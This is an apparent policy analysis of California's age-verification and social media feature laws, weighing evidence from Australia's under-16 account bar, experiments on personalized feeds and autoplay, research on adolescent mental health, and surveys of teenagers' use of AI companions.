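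### Sorting adults to find children

California has around 30 million adults and perhaps 1.5 million people aged 13 to 15, the age group the law most affects. To identify those teenagers, platforms have to check everyone's age. If the checks wrongly flagged even 1% of adults, 300,000 adults, or one for every five teenagers in that group, would have to appeal or give up their personalized feeds.

Supporters answer that most adults will reveal almost nothing. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks called AB 1043 a "privacy-first approach" in *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025), and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) described the signal as non-identifying. A 40-year-old enters her age once, and each app learns only that she is at least 18. This is much less intrusive than sending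 a passport photograph to every social media company. AB 1856 also bars apps from requesting extra information or sharing the signal for unrelated purposes.

The signal may be anonymous, but an app can attach it to an account that carries the user's name. AB 1043 also applies far beyond social media, requiring nearly every app to request the signal, including games and weather apps whose developers previously didn't know their users' ages. A dishonest developer could learn which of its users are children. California can seek penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation, but collecting them from a small company abroad would be difficult.

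EFF considers AB 1043 unconstitutional and says it makes operating systems and app stores "block young people from lawful speech" according to age, but the enacted revision doesn't require this. Under the revision, apps receive a user's age bracket, and other laws determine what they must do with it. EFF has a stronger case when it considers the laws together. In *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026), it argued that AB 1709 threatens the privacy of all Californians. A company facing a $25,000 penalty per child has good reason to ask for a face scan whenever it doubts the age bracket a phone sends, even if the law doesn't require one.

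In its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026), EPIC argued that, to limit the damage, an age check should control access only to harmful features and never to a whole service where people speak and read. The draft SB 976 rules follow this principle, so an adult who refuses a check could still use Instagram without a personalized feed. Under AB 1709, however, an adult who can't or won't prove her age may lose the whole service if the platform excludes under-16s instead of building accounts for them.

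The draft would also make platforms delete age-check data as soon as they no longer need it for compliance. This protects users if hackers break in, but it may conflict with other duties, because a company needs some record of a decision to hear an appeal or measure its error rate. In its comments, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised concerns about the retention rules. The state could let companies keep the result and date of a check while deleting the photograph.

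### How accurate age estimation is near 16

Software that estimates age from a face will matter most where the signal is missing or doubtful. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs. On comparable photographs, the average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in the new tests. These averages cover people of many ages, and errors for teenagers are usually smaller because faces change quickly at that age. The programs nearly always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

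Before Australia's age limit began, the government paid for a trial of age checks, run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests such products. In June 2025, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that, in early results from schools, face-scanning software had guessed students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

That accuracy is impressive for a program looking at a photograph, but it is not precise enough to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve and 85% of estimates fall within 18 months of the true age, the standard deviation is slightly more than one year. The table shows how often such a program would treat people of different ages as under 16. In the middle column, the platform accepts anyone who looks at least 16. In the last column, it accepts only those who look at least 18, to allow for error.

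| True age | Treated as under 16 if the pass mark is 16 | Treated as under 16 if the pass mark is 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 15½ | 68% | 99% |
| 16½ | 32% | 93% |
| 20 | Nearly 0% | 3% |

When an age check passes anyone it estimates to be 16 or older, almost a third of 15½-year-olds get through. Raising the threshold to 18 stops nearly all of them, but it also rejects most 16- and 17-year-olds and a few 20-year-olds. Platforms will prefer the higher threshold because they face penalties for letting children through and nothing comparable for turning away a 17-year-old. Those wrongly rejected will need another way to prove their age, and many 16-year-olds have no driver's license.

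Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly. The Australian broadcaster also reported that the software had taken some 15-year-olds for people in their twenties or thirties, which would almost never happen if the calculation above were exact. A child can try again with different lighting or ask an older brother to sit in front of the camera. But a platform can make fewer mistakes by combining the face scan with other evidence, such as the ages of a user's friends.

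### What happened to accounts in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but there are no penalties for children or parents.

The most cited figure in the California debate is the 4.7 million accounts removed in Australia within about a month. According to the Assembly privacy committee's April analysis, 2.5 million people held these accounts, an average of almost two each. That can't be quite right, because Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, and practically every one of them would have to have had an account and lost it. The committee probably mistook the size of the age group for the number of account holders.

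Meta said that by 11 December it had removed about 330,000 accounts on Instagram and 173,000 on Facebook. The government had estimated that Instagram had about 350,000 Australian users aged 13 to 15 and Facebook about 150,000. By those figures, Meta removed nearly everyone it was supposed to.

But a platform mostly knows its users' ages from the birth dates they gave when they joined. The first closures therefore fell most heavily on children who had given their real age, because they were easy to find. A 14-year-old who had claimed on Instagram to be 18 since she was ten was probably missing from both the government's estimate and Meta's removals. A platform could remove every child who had told the truth and still have a large number of underage users who had not.

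This explanation fits the March reports that Chamber of Progress cited against AB 1709, which found that many under-16s had kept accounts or opened new ones. The reports show that the first month's total was a poor measure of compliance. They are weaker evidence that the limit had failed. "Many" could mean a fifth of the previous users or four-fifths, and a child who went from four accounts to one may be spending much less time online.

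The official count of removed accounts can mislead because it doesn't measure what children do afterwards. Suppose a 14-year-old boy loses his accounts on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, then opens a new TikTok account with a false birth date and moves all his viewing there. The count rises by three, but he spends as much time online as before. The law has made things worse for him, because TikTok now treats him as an adult and may show him material it would have kept from a 14-year-old. The count would also rise by three for a girl who lost three accounts and spent less time online as a result.

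Britain has better data on one kind of evasion. In July 2025, it began requiring strong age checks on pornography and other material considered harmful to children. Many people responded by using a VPN, software that makes a device appear to be somewhere else. Ofcom, the regulator, found that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November, still more than a third above the earlier level. These totals don't separate children from adults, and many adults had reasons to avoid showing their faces to a pornography site.

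A VPN could work in California too, because AB 1709 protects only people in the state. If a teenager in Fresno uses one to appear to be in Nevada, a platform that relies on her internet address may leave her feed on. But her phone's age signal would still show that she is under 16, and Meta or TikTok could use her past locations to work out where she lives. In this respect, California's system should be harder to evade than Britain's.

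### Time spent and wellbeing

From 2011 until the start of 2022, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi and colleagues, 2018) compared national surveys from before and after the rule and found that it made practically no difference to how long the affected teenagers spent online. Phone games were exempt, so children could still play on their phones during those hours.

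China went further in 2019, when it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and required players to register under their real names. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play had declined. But the data didn't include players' ages. If minors made up a small part of the total, a real fall in their playing time might not have been detectable.

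Neither result is encouraging for rules that depend on identifying children, but both countries limited hours of play without making the games less appealing. AB 1709 instead sets no limit on how long a 15-year-old can watch TikTok, but removes two of the features most likely to keep her watching. Experiments on those features are needed to test whether removing them reduces the time teenagers spend or improves how they feel.

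Even with several years of data, Australia's experience will be of limited help in judging how age limits affect wellbeing. The limit took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers have no comparison group of Australian children who were exempt. They can compare teenagers before and after, or Australians with New Zealanders, but other things will have changed in the meantime. They also have to decide which children to study, because an average could hide a benefit for those who now sleep longer and a loss for isolated gay teenagers whose friends were all online.

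Researchers could measure the effects of California's age limits more precisely by comparing people just under 16 with those who have just turned 16. The two groups differ little, but only the older one may have autoplay or, with a parent's consent, a personalized feed. If the younger group slept noticeably longer, the law would be a likely cause. This would work only if platforms applied the age limit accurately and gave researchers access to usage data, neither of which AB 1709 guarantees.

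### Why an account bar is an imperfect guide

Australia and California ask platforms for different things, so account closures don't measure success in the same way in both places. Meta closed 330,000 Instagram accounts in Australia, as the country intended. If it closed that many in California, that would suggest the company had decided not to build an account that under-16s could keep. EFF fears that outcome, and Lowenthal says his bill avoids it.

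An Australian 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, and the next video may play automatically, but she loses her subscriptions and any parental controls attached to her account. A Californian of the same age could keep her subscriptions and parental controls but lose autoplay.

Children should have less reason to lie about their age in California than in Australia. An Australian who admits to being 15 loses contact with friends on the app, while a Californian would keep her messages and the accounts she follows. It is hard to guess how much less they will lie. A teenager who loves her TikTok feed may think TikTok without it is no better than no TikTok at all, and some will enter a false age on a new phone out of habit.

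Australia is a much better guide to how well platforms can find under-16s, because the same companies will use much the same software in both places. California adds the device signal, which should help platforms identify younger children whose parents set up their phones. But if TikTok missed a large share of Australian 14-year-olds who lied about their age, it will probably miss many of the Californians who entered a false age on their phones.

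AB 1709 also carries larger potential penalties than Australia's law. Australia's maximum penalty is about 33 million US dollars, and at AB 1709's rate for negligence, a platform could reach that sum with about 1,300 children. TikTok might have that many users under 16 in a single Californian school district. Penalties this large give companies a strong reason to search harder for children than they did in Australia, and an equally strong reason to stop serving anyone who might be 15.

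## Experiments and surveys on the restricted features

Even if platforms identify most Californians under 16, AB 1709 will help these children only if losing personalized feeds and autoplay changes how they spend their time, what they see or how they feel. Experiments suggest that teenagers would spend less time on the apps. Whether they would be happier is much less certain, because researchers have tested these features mainly on adults, and studies of teenagers usually measure their total use of social media.

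### Changing one feature at a time

A randomized experiment assigns people by chance to keep or lose a feature, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In the largest such test of feeds, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Kalra worked with a TikTok-like app in India to replace some users' personalized feeds with randomly chosen posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a newest-first one. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), half the participants turned autoplay off.

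| Study | People | Length | Effect on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalra | 8 million app users in India, 2 million of them with random posts | One month | 35% less time with random posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 active US users of X | Seven weeks | More engagement with the algorithmic feed |
| *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* | 76 US adults | 10 to 17 days | 21 fewer minutes a day without autoplay |

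Kalra's experiment is the most relevant to California because a feed of random posts uses no information about the viewer and would be lawful under AB 1709. The 35% fall came to only about five minutes a day among active users who watched in Hindi. American adolescents averaged 4.8 hours a day on social media in 2024, according to the Assembly privacy committee's April analysis. A 35% cut from that level would be about 1 hour 40 minutes a day, but such heavy users may not reduce their use by the same proportion.

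Some of the time saved went to other apps. In a follow-up survey, the users who had previously seen the most hateful posts reported spending more time on other platforms. The net reduction could be larger in California, because a statewide rule would remove the feature from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube at once, leaving teenagers fewer alternatives.

Kalra's results also bear on Meta's claim that personalization helps it deliver age-appropriate content. People with random feeds saw 27% fewer hateful posts on average, but the effect depended on what they had been watching before. Random selection cut the number by about half among those who had seen the most hateful posts. Those who had seen the fewest saw more of them, about 13 a month compared with 10 for similar users who kept the personalized feed.

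Removing personalization may therefore expose some teenagers to more unsuitable posts and others to fewer, although AB 1709 still lets Meta filter every minor's account. Unsuitable material also reaches teenagers through the personalized system. In Meta research quoted in the Assembly analysis, 19% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported seeing unwanted sexually explicit content on Instagram. That figure doesn't show what the same teenagers would have seen in an unpersonalized feed, and Meta is best placed to run that comparison.

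The random feed did little to change people's tastes. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a hateful post when they saw one than users with the ordinary feed, and Kalra found no difference in political attitudes afterwards. Similarly, a teenager with a strong interest in extreme dieting could still search for it after her feed stops showing it.

**Effects after the algorithm is switched off.** Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one became more conservative in their political opinions. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* also reports that the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. One reason was that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced to them.

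Something similar could happen in California, although findings about political opinions may not apply to mental health. A 15-year-old who loses TikTok's algorithmic feed in January will still follow the accounts she found through it, and their posts will fill her newest-first feed. AB 1709 may do more for a child who opens a first account in 2028.

In 2020, academics working with Meta gave consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the apps but saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and that their political attitudes hardly changed.

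In one study, Netflix viewers' sessions were 17 minutes shorter without autoplay, and viewers waited about 24 seconds longer between programs. That short pause seems to have been enough for some of them to stop watching. But the participants were all adults, only three of them under 25, and the researchers excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off.

TikTok also works differently, because a viewer already swipes to reach the next video. Having to tap each clip to play it as well might make little difference, or it might become tiresome after many clips and reduce use by more than turning off autoplay did on Netflix. The Netflix experiment measured only viewing, so it can't show whether anyone slept better or felt happier.

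Some evidence supports targeting features instead of total time. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested ways to interrupt infinite scrolling in a seven-day field study of 104 people. It cites earlier findings that interventions work better when they target specific features.

The main experiments on notifications are older. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Rello, 2016) describes one in which 30 people turned off all notifications for a day. They felt less distracted and more productive but, as the title suggests, also more anxious and lonely. A later 14-day trial, reviewed in *The Effects of Smartphones on Well-Being* (2020), delivered notifications in three batches a day. Participants were happier and less stressed than people who received notifications as usual, apparently because they could concentrate better.

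That trial supports delaying notifications more than turning them off, so it is better evidence for the night and school-hour blocks in Meta's settlement than for SB 1119, which turns notifications off by default for minors who use chatbots.

### Cutting down or quitting

In other experiments, researchers ask people to use social media less or give it up. This is a bigger change than AB 1709 makes, so the results give a rough idea of the most it could achieve. The comparison is imperfect because someone who quits also loses messages from friends, which AB 1709 would not restrict.

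In one of the largest experiments, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid about 35,000 adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. They reported in 2025 that people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations and came mainly from women under 25.

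A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the group past about two in every hundred people. That person would probably not notice, but the effect can still matter across a state. Suppose 15% of California's roughly 1.5 million 13- to 15-year-olds have serious depressive symptoms, and they all improve by 0.06 standard deviations, as does everyone else in the age group. If scores follow a bell curve, the share with serious symptoms falls to about 13.7%, which is about 20,000 fewer teenagers. This estimate assumes that losing a feed helps as much as quitting and that teenagers respond as adults do, but there is little evidence for either assumption.

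Researchers disagree about the average effect partly because they disagree about which experiments to combine. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. They argued that someone who quits social media for three days may feel restless and cut off, and that the benefits may come only later. The Assembly analysis reports Haidt's finding that one in seven studies lasting a week or less showed an improvement.

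This objection is reasonable, because a state law lasts for years and its effect in the first week hardly matters. But dividing studies by length after seeing their results makes it easy to choose a dividing line that favors one side. Haidt and his colleagues also list 24 experiments and natural experiments, 19 of which found significant evidence of harm. Counting studies this way gives a study of 50 students the same weight as one of 20,000, and it doesn't show how large the harm was. In 2025, Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 randomized trials and found a small but statistically significant benefit of about 0.17.

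Cutting down on social media for several weeks probably makes people feel slightly better on average, but part of the improvement may occur because participants know they are cutting down and many expect it to help. Kalra's experiment largely avoided this problem because the users had not volunteered for it.

People who are already struggling may gain more from limiting social media. In a Canadian trial, students with symptoms of anxiety and depression who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less anxious and depressed, and their fear of missing out fell. The trial's limit is closer to SB 976's one-hour default than to AB 1709, and the trial can't show how a limit would affect students without those symptoms.

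Many adults also say they use social media more than they would like. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that digital addiction drives roughly a third of social media use. By addiction they mean habits and poor self-control, which is broader than a medical diagnosis. If something similar is true of teenagers, many might welcome a less absorbing app. But AB 1709 can't separate the recommendations a 15-year-old regrets watching from the ones she values.

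Nearly all these experiments changed the app for scattered individuals while their friends kept using it as before. Under a statewide rule, a teenager's friends in California would lose the feed too. Haidt expects this to make cutting down easier, because nobody is left out. The rule could also make the app duller if friends post less when fewer people see their posts. Researchers can learn which effect is larger only by studying a rule that applies to whole groups of friends.

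### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Haidt's case begins with the sharp rise in anxiety and depression among American teenagers from the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. Girls were affected more than boys. In 2020, hospitals admitted young teenage girls for self-harm at three times the 2010 rate, according to the Assembly analysis. Haidt also points to similar trends in other Western countries, which American problems such as the opioid epidemic cannot easily explain.

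Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that the data show at most a correlation. She thinks economic hardship, violence, discrimination and social isolation explain the rise better. Others suspect that young people have become more willing to report distress. That explanation is harder to apply to hospital admissions, although changes in how hospitals screen patients and record self-harm can affect those figures too. The timing of the rise can't establish its cause, because a great deal changed in teenagers' lives after 2010.

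Most researchers on both sides of the debate accept that heavy social media users tend to report worse mental health. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski compared the risk to that of eating potatoes, but they counted every kind of screen use, including television. Orben later put the correlation between social media use and lower wellbeing at 0.10 to 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

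If teenagers were divided into two equal groups, heavier and lighter users, a correlation of that size would mean that about 53% to 55% of the heavier users were in the more distressed half of all teenagers, compared with 45% to 47% of the lighter users. A doctor could learn very little about most teenagers' mental health from how much they use the platforms.

Committee staff noted that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is similar, at 0.11. A weak correlation can therefore reflect a serious harm, but the comparison doesn't establish that this one does, because the evidence that lead is harmful also includes toxicology and decades of other research.

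The link looks stronger among heavy users. A British study of 10,904 14-year-olds found that girls who used social media for more than five hours a day had 50% more depressive symptoms than those who used it for less than three. For boys, the difference was 35%. If heavy use causes these symptoms, a law that mainly reduces the longest sessions could do more good than the average correlation suggests.

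A girl may spend more time on her phone because she is depressed, so researchers follow the same children for years to see which comes first. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, the American Academy of Pediatrics cites a 2025 study which found that increases in preteens' social media use predicted later increases in depressive symptoms. In a 2026 British study of more than 2,300 pupils, those who used social media for over three hours a day at age 11 or 12 were more likely to have developed symptoms of depression by 13 to 15. Haidt counts 25 of 33 such studies as evidence of causation, and they are probably his strongest evidence about teenagers in particular.

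Odgers also draws on long-term studies, arguing that when they find a link, it is often because young people who already have mental health problems go on to use social media more. She cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent relationship between Facebook's spread and people's wellbeing. Studies on both sides can miss a third cause, such as a family breakdown that makes a child unhappy and leaves the child alone with a phone.

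A natural experiment deals with this problem better. Facebook reached American colleges at different times, so Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. They linked its arrival to a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in anxiety. But Facebook spread through these colleges mostly between 2004 and 2006, before it had autoplay or today's personalized feed, so any harm to those students must have come from something else about it. The researchers suspected that students compared themselves unfavorably with others, which teenagers can still do in a chronological feed of their friends' posts.

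Some teenagers could lose out from the restrictions. Singh and colleagues (2026) followed more than 100,000 Australian adolescents for three years and found that moderate users of social media had better wellbeing than both the heaviest users and those who used none. Among boys in late adolescence, using none carried greater risks than heavy use. The study can't show that abstaining hurt these boys, because having few friends may have both lowered their wellbeing and given them less reason to use social media.

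These results favor banning features over banning accounts. AB 1709 could move some heavy users toward moderate use without forcing anyone to quit, if platforms keep accounts open to under-16s. If platforms close those accounts instead, some teenagers may go from moderate use to none.

The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory warned of a "profound risk of harm", but also said that the support young people from racial, ethnic and sexual minorities find online can protect them against stress. The feed experiments were not designed to test whether isolated teenagers would still find this support without personalized recommendations.

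Long-term studies are the best source on what happens to teenagers over several years. But they mostly measure hours of use, and count an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of watching recommended videos. California therefore can't use them to predict what will happen if TikTok keeps the videos but stops choosing them for each viewer.

### Teenagers and AI companions

Evidence for limiting chatbots comes mainly from surveys. Wiener's CalMatters story on the signing said nearly a third of teenagers in a recent survey found talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends. The story linked to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), but that report does not include the question. The figure comes from the organization's 2025 survey, announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

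*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey that asked 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 how conversations with AI companions compare with conversations with their real-life friends. About 21% found the AI conversations equally satisfying, 10% found them more satisfying and 67% found them less satisfying.

The report lists all 1,060 teenagers as respondents to this question, although 28% of them had never used an AI companion and could only have guessed. If everyone in the 31% was a user, they made up about 43% of users. If the report is wrong and only the 758 users answered, the 31% equals about 22% of all teenagers. Either way, most respondents preferred talking to their friends.

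Other answers were also less alarming than the headline. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 39% had practiced social skills with a chatbot and then used them in real life. But a third had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Some of these habits may have changed since Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, as Robb notes in a later presentation.

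A 2026 survey covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among daily AI users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may turn to AI more, so the survey can't show that AI made them lonely. Its definition of AI also includes search summaries and homework tools, so a daily user might never discuss feelings with a chatbot. Only 5% of children said they would go to a chatbot first with their feelings or personal problems, compared with 14% of those who often felt lonely.

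Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law and has campaigned for limits on AI companions, so it has an interest in what these surveys find. However, it published results that weaken its case, and both samples were meant to represent the whole country. The 2026 survey's low response rate is a bigger concern. Only about 4% of the people originally approached took part, a figure that accounts for everyone who declined to join the polling panel. Weighting can correct for age or income, but not for every difference between families who answer surveys and those who don't.

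**The two-hour limit.** Both reports group children by how often they use AI, so they provide little evidence on whether two hours a day is the right limit. Fang and colleagues (2025) came closer with an experiment that assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may again have led to heavier use. A convincing test would randomly assign teenagers different time limits and measure their sleep, mood and friendships over several months.

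Such a test should also measure what children lose. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, as did 48% of the lonely children in that group. The test should cover homework too, because 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI rely on it for schoolwork every day. Children who find it hard to concentrate on assignments use it more often than their classmates. For them, the limit might encourage more independent work or cut off help they need.
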